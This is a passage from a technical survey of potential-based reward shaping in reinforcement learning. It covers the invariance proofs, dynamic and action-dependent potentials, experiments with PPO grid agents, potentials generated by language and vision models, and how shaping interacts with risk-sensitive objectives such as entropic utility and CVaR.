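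Time limits need the same treatment. If training stops a run after a fixed number of steps T, the state the agent is in counts as final, and Grześ's rule sets its potential to zero for that run. The state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Without this correction, shaping leaves a remainder of up to γᵀ times the largest potential. In the lava task, with a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, that is about 4% of the largest potential. It would be about 60% with a limit of 50 steps, and 100% without discounting.

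### The same discount factor in both places

The proof requires the discount factor γ in the bonus to equal the one in the agent's return. Grześ shows why by counting visits. In discounted terms, the expected number of departures from a state equals γ times the expected number of arrivals, plus the probability of starting there. The bonus subtracts Φ for each departure and adds γΦ for each arrival, so these terms cancel except for the one from the starting state. If each arrival added any other amount, they would not cancel.

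A common mistake is to leave γ out of the bonus and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This makes the reward for each step too large by (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In the corridor, with Φ(S1) = 3, the excess is 0.3 for each arrival at S1. Looping is then worth about 1.6 and walking to the goal 9.3, so walking to the goal is still the best policy. With Φ(S1) = 30, the excess is 3, the same as the original bonus that made looping the better policy, and looping is again worth 15.8 and walking to the goal 12.

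A designer can make the same mistake by accident. Researchers often try several values of γ to see which trains best, and if the bonus code keeps the old value, the surplus is the difference between the two values times Φ(s′). Wang and colleagues note that nothing enforces the discount correction in the bonuses their language model wrote, so the theorem does not guarantee that these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

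### Potentials for actions

A potential on states can express that being near the door is good. Advice often concerns actions instead, such as "turn right here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too. In their "look-ahead" version, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but the identity for the Q-values becomes

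Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The amount subtracted now differs between actions, so it can change their ranking. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the step from S1 to the goal and gives it a potential of 3, with 0 for every other action. For an agent that otherwise heads for the goal, shaping lowers the value of that step from 10 to 7 and leaves the value of going back at 8.1. The recommended action now looks worse than going back, because the agent loses the potential when it takes that action.

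To fix this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing and picks the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the values of 10 and 8.1. An action-dependent potential is therefore guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the designer also changes the rule for selecting actions.

### Potentials that change during training

The early proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. Designers may want to revise it as they, or the agent, learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case. If Φₖ is the potential in use at step k, the bonus is

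F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The bonus for entering a state and the deduction for leaving it then use the same potential value, even if the designer changes the potential in between. Suppose S1 has a potential of 3 when the agent enters it, and the agent receives a bonus of 2.7. The designer then lowers the potential to 0. If the deduction used the new value, the agent would lose nothing on leaving and keep the 2.7. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, it still loses 3, and the new value applies from its next arrival. The total again comes to −Φ₀(s₀), as long as the potentials stay bounded in a task that never ends, or are zero where a run stops.

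Revisions to the potential can come from almost any source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, using a model that interprets images and text. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience. On this view, the proof then applies to a larger problem whose states include those quantities, and it does not establish that the best policy for the original problem is unchanged.

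Many modern agents also store past steps and learn from them again later, which makes it easy to mix old and new versions of the potential. If the program keeps the old potential for s but recalculates the one for s′, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential gives a bonus that is valid as long as that potential stays fixed, but each revision changes the rewards the agent is learning from.

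### Can any reward be turned into a potential?

Advice can be hard to express as a potential and much easier to express directly as a reward, such as a point for every step to the right. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to convert any such reward into potential-based form automatically. The method combines the two extensions, using a potential that depends on the action and changes during training.

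Write the advice as a reward, R†. Alongside its usual Q-values, the agent learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the advice, −R†. Once these values settle, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

and rearranging gives

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

The left-hand side is the average look-ahead bonus, so on average the agent receives the intended advice as a potential-based bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the bonus shifts the Q-values only by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If the table starts at zero, the agent would not need to add anything back when choosing actions.

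They tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem. An agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave a point for every step right or down. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the agent got worse over time as it learned to go round in circles. With the converted advice, it learned faster than an agent with no advice. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they stopped each attempt at 10,000 steps. With γ = 0.8 throughout, the agent with converted advice averaged 8,662 steps at the end of training, against 6,357 with the advice added directly and 5,115 with no advice.

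The two theoretical claims are hard to reconcile, though. If the bonus F equals R† on average, an agent that learns from R + F is, on average, learning from R + R†. Adding R† directly can change the best policy, as it did for the circling agent, so adding the converted version should be able to change it too.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The earlier proof added up the bonuses from the first step of training, but an agent choosing an action at step t cares about the rewards from step t onwards, and the bonuses from then on add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the current potential. Starting the table at zero therefore removes the shift only at the first step. After that, Φₜ differs between actions and can change their ranking. Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials avoid the problem because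 they depend only on the state, so the shift is the same for every action.

The original experiments used only helpful advice, which could not expose the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal, and an advice reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The agent using the 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more. An agent maximising R + R† would be expected to behave this way, because from a square beside the goal, stepping away and returning forever collects 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, in advice, while entering the goal is worth 1.

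Adding the current potential back when choosing actions let the agent find the best policy despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. According to Behboudian and colleagues, this happens because good advice drives Φ further below zero as training goes on, while the Q-values still reflect earlier potentials that were closer to zero. Adding the latest potential therefore subtracts too much from the actions that the advice recommends. They instead left the reward alone and used the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions directly, with a weight that fades to zero.

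## How shaping changes learning when the best policy stays the same

A potential-based bonus does not change the best policy, but an agent in training has not yet found that policy. It starts from guesses, tries some actions at random, and trains for a limited number of steps, often with a neural network that can only approximate the values it is learning. Two bonuses that preserve the same best policy can therefore produce very different agents.

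### A potential as a set of starting values

For agents that keep a table of Q-values, a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as a change to the table's starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the bonus, and the other receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every step.

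The three-square corridor shows why. The goal gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and S1 has a potential of 3. The first agent's table starts at 0 everywhere, and the second agent's starts at 3 for both actions in S1. Q-learning moves each estimate by a fraction of its error, which is r + γ max Q(s′, a′) minus the current estimate.

| Step | Error with the bonus | Error with raised starting values |
|---|---|---|
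| S0 to S1 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.7 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| S1 to the goal | (10 − 3) + 0 − 0 = 7 | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 |

The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) directly to one agent's error. The other agent's raised starting values add the same amount through its estimates for the next and current states. The two agents' Q-values therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their Q-values gives both agents the same action probabilities. Most common rules work this way, including ε-greedy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value except for a fixed share of random actions.

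*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict because they include an identical sequence of experiences. In tabular learning, that assumption matters little, because two agents with the same action probabilities will have the same experiences on average. The requirements for a table and a fixed potential are more restrictive.

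Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent uses a table can skip the bonus and write the potential into the table as its initial values. Although the agent receives the bonus at every step, the bonuses together help it no more than good initial values would.

### Good and bad first guesses

A first guess at the values can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. An estimate that is too high falls once the agent tries the action, so the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. When estimates are too low, the agent may keep repeating the first action that turned out slightly better than expected.

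*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that an agent's starting Q-values matter even with an ideal potential. On a 25-by-25 grid, the potential of each state was set to its true value under the best policy. Every best action then earns exactly 0, including the shaping bonus, and every other action earns less. Agents whose Q-values all started at 1 or at −1 did not learn the task in 100,000 steps, even though a single try should be enough to recognise a good action. With Q-values starting at 1, an agent has to try every action, possibly several times. With a start of −1, a poor action can look better than the best one if the agent tries it first. Starting at 0 worked, and starting values slightly too low for the best actions worked better.

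Setting the starting values of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)c. To raise those rewards by b, the designer sets c = b/(γ − 1). Müller and Kudenko choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the starting Q-value and r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The first time the agent tries a step, its estimate then rises if the original bonus was positive and falls if it was negative.

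The shift has a drawback at the end of a run, where the potential must stay at zero. With γ = 0.95, a reward of −1 per step and Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1 and c = −20. Ordinary steps then have a reward of 0, but the step that ends the run gets an extra reward of 20, wherever the run ends.

In grid worlds with a reward only at the goal, agents learned within 250,000 steps only when b matched the formula. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching b was again the only one that helped, but some agents learned quickly and others didn't learn at all. Müller and Kudenko stopped each run after 250 steps and treated the last state as final, so an agent that timed out also earned the extra 20. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier run had timed out.

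The shift also helped agents that use neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. They did best with b = 1, the value the formula gives if Q₀ is near 0.

Discounting can also turn the bonus for a small step in the right direction into a penalty. Suppose the potential on the 25-by-25 grid rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps to the goal, with γ = 0.95. Each step raises the potential by about 0.02, but discounting takes 5% off the potential after the step. Once the potential passes about 0.4, the discount exceeds the gain, so a step towards the goal earns a negative bonus. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially. Replacing each potential Φ with 32^Φ, for example, makes the potential grow by a factor of about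 1.07 with each step towards the goal, which more than offsets the 5% discount everywhere on the grid.

### Neural networks and policy gradients

Wiewiora's proof does not apply to neural networks. Updating a network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a state's starting values may change before the agent first visits it. Wiewiora left continuous state spaces as an open question.

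Many recent experiments use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate V(s). It adjusts the policy according to the critic's errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Khabibullaev and Dandekar's *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the source of the lava example in the previous section, gives a version of Wiewiora's identity for this case. If the critic has learned V − Φ from the shaped rewards, its error is

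r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The potentials cancel once the critic's estimates have adjusted to the bonus, so the bonus affects the policy only until then. The estimates may never fully adjust if the potential depends on something the critic cannot observe. Rescaling rewards during training also makes the cancellation only approximate.

### Walls, lava and a limited view

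Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested these effects on 160 PPO agents, each of which had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single opening in a barrier. The barrier was a wall in one task, SimpleCrossing, and lava in the other, LavaCrossing. Stepping into lava ended the run without reward. The layout changed every run. The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, both equal to minus the distance to the goal and scaled to −1 at the start. The *straight-line* potential ignores the barrier, while the *shortest-path* potential counts the steps needed to go around it. A control group received a bonus that was not potential-based, which rewarded every gain in the straight-line potential without penalising losses. Everything else stayed the same, and they preregistered their main comparisons.

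The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning and a better final policy both raise the figure. Each figure is a mean over ten agents.

| Training signal | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
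| Gains-only bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line potential on the lava task. Its advantage over the task reward alone was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, most failures on the lava task were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent had not crossed the barrier. Agents needed help finding the opening, which the shortest-path potential provides. On the wall task, agents learned well without shaping, and the straight-line potential made them worse with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

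None of the 20 control agents learned either task. Their bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the difference must come from leaving out the deductions. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and gains up to 0.118 each time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats this forever collects about 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) = 2.0, roughly as much as it would get by going to the goal.

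### Why agents died more often

Early in training, both potentials led more agents into the lava. The table shows the share of runs that ended in the lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

| Training signal | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The size of single bonuses may explain this. As in the previous section's lava example, an agent halfway to the goal earns 0.5 at once for stepping into lava, but at most 0.12 for a safe step. An agent that keeps walking collects the rest later, but an untrained critic does not yet predict those bonuses, so the lava looks like the better choice.

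This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shortest-path potential creates an even larger gap. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava again earns 0.5, but the best safe step earns only about 0.09. Agents with this potential still died less often than those with the straight-line potential, probably because it led them to the opening instead of straight at the lava.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of squares next to the lava. This did not help, and the agents died in 56.3% of early runs. This may be because the bonus for stepping from a square s into the lava is −Φ(s), so lowering the square's potential raises the bonus.

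### Agents stuck in loops

With the shortest-path potential, seven of the ten agents learned the wall task with the smaller view almost perfectly, but the other three went round in loops and never learned it. No agent failed this way with the task reward alone.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that agents were failing because a negative potential gives a small bonus for standing still. At the starting square, the bonus is (0.99 − 1) × (−1) = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324-step limit. Discounting removes this advantage from the agent's objective, but the failing agents still collected more undiscounted reward in runs that timed out (2.5 to 2.8) than in runs that reached the goal (about 2.1).

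To test the idea, they trained ten more agents with 1 added to the potential, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of the ten still never learned. The change also lowered the bonus for the final step into the goal by 1, turning it into a penalty of about 0.92, and these agents did worse overall than agents without shaping. The cause of the loops remains unknown. A critic with such a small view may be unable to learn V − Φ, because the potential depends on the agent's position on a map it cannot see.

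### The agent's own estimates as the potential

The true value of each state makes a very good potential, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate instead:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. This takes one changed line of code and no knowledge of the task.

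They proved that when the Q-values are stored in a table, learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final Q-values are then lower than the usual ones by η/(1 + η) times the true value of the state. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change. No fixed potential produces the same updates, so Wiewiora's account does not apply.

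With γ = 0.99, the proof covers η only up to about 0.005, but the Atari experiments used values from 0.5 to 10, and about 2 worked best.

Performance rose by more than 10% in 21 of 40 games and fell in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because for each game Adamczyk and colleagues trained five agents with each of six values of η and then picked the best value. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level.

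Part of the gain may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simpler algorithm that learns only state values, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third of their size. Their Atari agents used a more complicated update, but comparing them with agents that had a higher learning rate would help separate this effect from guidance.

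### When shaping provably saves data

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that prior knowledge can reduce the experience an agent needs, though their method does not use a potential-based bonus. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state, and an exploration algorithm uses it in two ways.

The algorithm, UCBVI, gives rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. Gupta and colleagues scale this bonus by Ṽ, so the agent spends less time exploring states where Ṽ is low. They also cap the agent's value estimates at βṼ(s), with β large enough that the true best value never exceeds the cap.

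Suppose the designer's estimate for an unexplored corridor is 2 and β is 1.5, so the corridor can be worth at most 3. If the agent already knows a route worth 4, it can ignore the corridor and anything reachable only through it. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate can let it rule out the half without the goal.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total return an agent loses over T runs by not following the best policy from the start. One part of their bound on regret grows with log T and depends on the task and the quality of the estimate. The other part grows with √T but includes only the states that the estimate could not rule out, so the savings are large if the estimate rules out most states.

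A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong the potential is, but this method needs a well-chosen cap. If β is too small, the cap can make the agent miss the best route, and if β is very large, the cap rules out almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to find a suitable β during training.

### Guidance from language and vision models

Someone still has to supply the potential or the estimate, and in 2026 several researchers gave that job to language and vision models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps the potential form. A small model that interprets images and text looks at two pictures of a robot at work, together with a short description of the goal, and picks the picture that shows more progress. A second network learns a score r for each picture such that the model prefers picture i to picture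 j with probability

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The method maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. The upper limit is below the goal's reward of 1 so that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward.

The model chose correctly 48% to 59% of the time on four table-top tasks and 60% to 75% on three kitchen tasks, where always picking the first picture would score 49.5%. On the table-top tasks, it chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, regardless of their order. Agents trained with this potential still learned faster than agents trained with the task reward alone on five tasks, and slightly faster on the two where the model did no better than chance.

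An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses this kind of score directly as a reward. With the task reward added, it did about as well on two of those five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. This fits the theory, since errors in the score can change what the agent learns to do when the score is used as a reward, but can only slow learning when it is used as a potential.

Another test on a door-opening task replaced the model with a labeller of known accuracy. When every label was wrong, agents at first did worse than those without shaping but later overtook them. The bonus may therefore help partly by making agents explore more, whether or not the labels are correct.

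Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, also aim for a potential-based bonus. A language model divides a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They argue that this rating can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. But their bonus, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the same subgoal g in both terms, so the terms from successive steps don't cancel when the subgoal changes.

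Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent completes "pick up the key", which raises its rating to 1. Shaping adds 0.9 to its reward for reaching the new state. The subgoal then becomes "open the door", on which the agent's rating is only 0.1, so shaping subtracts 0.1 when the agent leaves that state. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this, in line with Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials.

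Hounwanou and colleagues checked the guarantee on a three-state problem, but this check did not cover changes of subgoal. They also trained agents on a key-and-door task, but switched the shaping off because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks. This experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether the ratings speed up learning.

### Reward code without a potential

Wang and colleagues had a language model write bonuses as program code, and these bonuses are not potential-based. One of them added 0.02 to the reward for every forward step on DoorKey, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task in about 5% of runs.

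Letting the model revise its code after short trial runs gave much better results. On KeyCorridor, another task of finding a key and opening a door, agents succeeded in 11.7% of runs without a bonus, 31.2% with code from a single attempt and 86.7% with revised code. Extra training could not explain the gain on DoorKey, where agents without a bonus reached only 4.7% when given as much training as the revised version.

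The revised version had better instructions as well as feedback from the trials, so Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They gave three language models a full description of the programming interface and the same warnings about common faults, then tested each model with and without revision. Revision raised the average success rate in five of the six combinations of model and task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Claude Opus 5, single-attempt code already reached 91.1% on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from the instructions.

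The choice of reward function affected success far more than the random seed did, at least on DoorKey. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated functions and five seeds, and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the function. They did not test potential-based versions of the same bonuses, which would have removed the incentive to walk in circles but might also have lost some of the gains.

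### Putting the advice into action selection

A designer can avoid these problems with the bonus by leaving the reward alone. Behboudian and colleagues proposed this after finding the flaw in the 2015 method for converting advice into a potential. In their method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, the agent learns one table of values, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice. As *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the rule, the agent picks the action with the highest

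Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a),

and the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. The advice can take any form, since it never enters the rewards from which the agent learns Q. Once ξ reaches 0, the agent chooses by the task values alone.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has already learned that stepping forwards from S1 is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1. Bad advice gives stepping back a value of 3 and stepping forwards a value of 0. With ξ = 1, stepping back scores 11.1, so the agent turns away from the goal. It starts going forwards once ξ drops below 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. If ξ falls evenly over 1,000 runs, the agent follows the bad advice for roughly the first 370.

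In Behboudian and colleagues' experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. According to the later paper, the fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has no obvious way to set the schedule.

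## Applying a utility function to the total reward

The guarantees for potential-based shaping assume that the agent maximises its expected return, E[G]. A designer may instead want an agent that avoids bad outcomes, even if its average return is lower. One way to do this is to maximise E[U(G)], the expected utility of a run's total reward, which can depend on the spread of the returns as well as their average. Skalse and Abate found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) that an ordinary reward function cannot express most such objectives.

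Under such an objective, a potential-based bonus can change which policy is best.

### The square-root lottery

Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of 4 and a lottery that gives a reward of 0 or 9 with equal probability. The lottery's average reward is 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses the lottery.

Now let U be the square root. The sure reward has a utility of 2, and the lottery has an expected utility of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so the agent takes the sure reward. The square root is *concave*, which means that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. Increasing the reward from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the agent's utility, while reducing it from 4 to 0 subtracts 2.

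The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the guaranteed reward that has the same utility as the lottery. Here it is 1.5² = 2.25. The lottery's average reward of 4.5 minus the certainty equivalent is the *risk premium*, which is how much average reward the agent would give up to avoid the risk.

Adding 100 to every outcome reverses the choice.

| Objective | Sure reward | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
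| Expected return | 4 | 4.5 | Lottery |
| Expected square root | 2 | 1.5 | Sure reward |
| Expected square root, with 100 added to every outcome | 10.198 | 10.220 | Lottery |

The square root is almost a straight line between 100 and 109, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. The risk premium falls from 2.25 to about 0.05, and the agent chooses the lottery because its average is higher.

### How shaping can add the 100

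A designer can add this 100 by accident. If the start state has a potential of −100 and the final state has a potential of 0, the bonus for the agent's one step is γ × 0 − (−100) = 100, whichever option it picks. In a longer run, the bonuses telescope to the same total, −Φ(s₀) = 100.

Adding 100 to every policy's return doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected return, but it can make a cautious agent gamble if the agent maximises the expected square root of its return. This is an example of Vamplew and colleagues' concern about combining shaping with non-linear utility functions. Negative starting potentials, which raise every total, are common because designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Positive starting potentials cause a different problem because they lower every total. With a starting potential of 5, the lottery can end with a total of −5, which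 has no real square root.

The designer can prevent this shift by setting the potential to zero at every possible start state, as well as wherever a run ends. The bonuses then add up to zero in every run, so they don't change its utility under any utility function. The designer can also leave the potential alone and add Φ(s₀) to the total before applying U, which cancels the shift.

### Objectives that a constant does not affect

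Some objectives do not need this remedy. One is exponential utility, U(G) = −e^(βG), where β is a negative number. Adding a constant c to every return multiplies every utility by the same positive factor, e^(βc), so the ranking stays the same. The certainty equivalent under this utility is the *entropic utility*:

(1/β) log E[e^(βG)].

Adding c to every return adds exactly c to this number. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, give an approximation for β near zero:

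E[G] + (β/2) Var[G].

A negative β therefore penalises variance, and a positive β rewards it. With β = −0.1, the lottery over 0 and 9 is worth 3.52, so the agent prefers the sure 4. With β = −0.01, the lottery is worth 4.40, so the agent prefers it. Adding 100 to every outcome raises all these values by 100, so neither choice changes.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs:

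CVaR_τ(G) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the return at the t-th quantile, so that q(0.1) marks the top of the worst tenth. For the lottery over 0 and 9, the worst half of outcomes averages 0 and the worst 90% averages 4. An agent with any τ below 0.9 therefore takes the sure reward. Adding a constant raises every quantile by that constant, and so raises the average of the worst ones by the same amount.

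CVaR is not the expectation of one fixed utility function, but it is closely related to one. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a result from 2011 that amounts to

CVaR_τ(G) = max over k of { k − E[max(k − G, 0)] / τ }.

For a given threshold k, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its return falls short of k. The designer then searches for the best k.

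### When the advice is itself uncertain

A potential is normally a single number for each state, but an adviser may be unsure what that number should be. For example, a doctor might describe a treatment by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee studied such random potentials in *Distributional Reward Shaping* (2022).

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the agent maximises expected return. Shaping turns the task return Z from a state s into Z − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of s. The expected return becomes E[Z] − Φ(s), so every action in s loses the same amount and the best action stays the same.

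The proof fails for other objectives, because a random potential can cancel the risk of a gamble. Suppose an agent maximises the average of its worst half of outcomes, and can take either a sure 4 or a lottery over 0 and 10. The potential is also random, and always equals what the lottery would give.

| Option | If the lottery pays 0 | If the lottery pays 10 | Average | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
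| Sure reward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sure reward, with shaping | 4 | −6 | −1 | −6 |
| Lottery, with shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery's average return is 1 higher than the sure reward's, with or without shaping. Judged by the worst half of outcomes, the sure reward is better without shaping but the lottery is better with it, because subtracting the potential makes the lottery safe and the sure reward risky.

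Gimelfarb and colleagues identify two exceptions. Entropic utility keeps the ranking if the potential and the return are independent. An average over one tail keeps it if the shaped return and the potential always rise and fall together. The example doesn't meet this second condition, because the shaped return of the sure option falls when the potential rises. A designer would rarely know enough about how the advice relates to the task to rely on either exception.

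They solve this by first reducing the advice to a single number, using the agent's own measure of risk. In the example, the worst half of the potential averages 0, so the agent would use a potential of 0 in that state. Any fixed number would preserve the ranking, but this one also reflects the adviser's warnings about danger. If the potential of each state equals the utility of the best return available from it, the shaped utility is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. The agent can then recognise a good action at once, as with the ideal potential in Müller and Kudenko's grid.

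These results all assume that adding a constant to the total reward changes the measure of risk by the same amount, so they do not apply to an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward. Gimelfarb and colleagues give proofs and examples but no experiments.

### What the agent has to remember

Suppose the agent is offered the square-root lottery partway through a run, having collected either nothing or 100. It should take the sure reward if it has collected nothing and gamble if it has collected 100. The current state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot choose correctly in both.

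The usual solution is to include the reward so far in the state. Pires and colleagues call this record the *stock* and update it after each reward r by

new stock = (old stock + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of the present step. With γ = 0.9, a first reward of 9 becomes a stock of 10, because a reward of 10 on the second step would also add 9 to the return.

The agent also needs to know more than the average return for each action. In the method of Pires and colleagues, it learns the whole distribution of the return still to come. To compare actions, it adds the stock to each possible return, applies U and averages the results.

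Linear and exponential utilities are the exceptions here too. Pires and colleagues cite a proof that, for undiscounted tasks of limited length, these are the only expected utilities that step-by-step methods can optimise without a stock. As with shaping, the reason is that reward already collected is a constant added to everything that follows.

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which plan maximises CVaR, but the best choice can still depend on the reward received so far. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3, and maximises the average return of its worst half of runs. Those are the runs that began with 0, and gambling in them raises their average from 1 to 1.5, so the best plan is to gamble after a 0. But if the agent applies the same measure afresh after receiving the 0, it takes the sure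 1, because the worst half of the lottery's outcomes give 0. Jonnalagadda and colleagues list this *time-inconsistency* among the difficulties of optimising CVaR. Minimising the expected shortfall below a threshold k fixed at the start avoids it. With k = 5, the expected shortfall after a 0 is 3.5 for the lottery and 4 for the sure reward, so the agent still gambles as planned.

Discounting complicates exponential utility as well. Later rewards count for less, so the risks they carry also shrink, and the agent should become less cautious as the run goes on. An exact method replaces β with βγᵗ at step t. Jonnalagadda and colleagues keep β fixed and apply the entropic formula one step at a time:

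V(s) = r + γ (1/β) log E[e^(βV(s′))].

They prove that this equation has exactly one solution, and that repeatedly improving a policy with it leads to the best policy. However, that policy is best for a slightly different objective, because the formula measures risk at each step instead of over the whole return. For any policy, the gap between its values under the two objectives vanishes as β approaches zero.

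Designers can also use the starting stock to control what the agent aims for. Pires and colleagues consider an agent that receives 1 for each apple it collects and maximises −|stock + return|. It should collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. They also trained a single agent on the video game Pong that could reach a range of chosen scores, depending on its starting stock. Shaping can make the same kind of change without the designer noticing. A potential of −100 at the start affects the square-root agent exactly as a starting stock of 100 would.

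### Effects on which route an agent takes

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) calculate the best choices in a small grid where an agent commits to one of six targets, each farther away than the last. With γ = 0.8, the best target is different at each of three levels of caution.

| Objective | Best target | Its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Second | 70 or 0, with equal probability |
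| Entropic utility, β = −0.5 | Third | 40 or 10, with equal probability |
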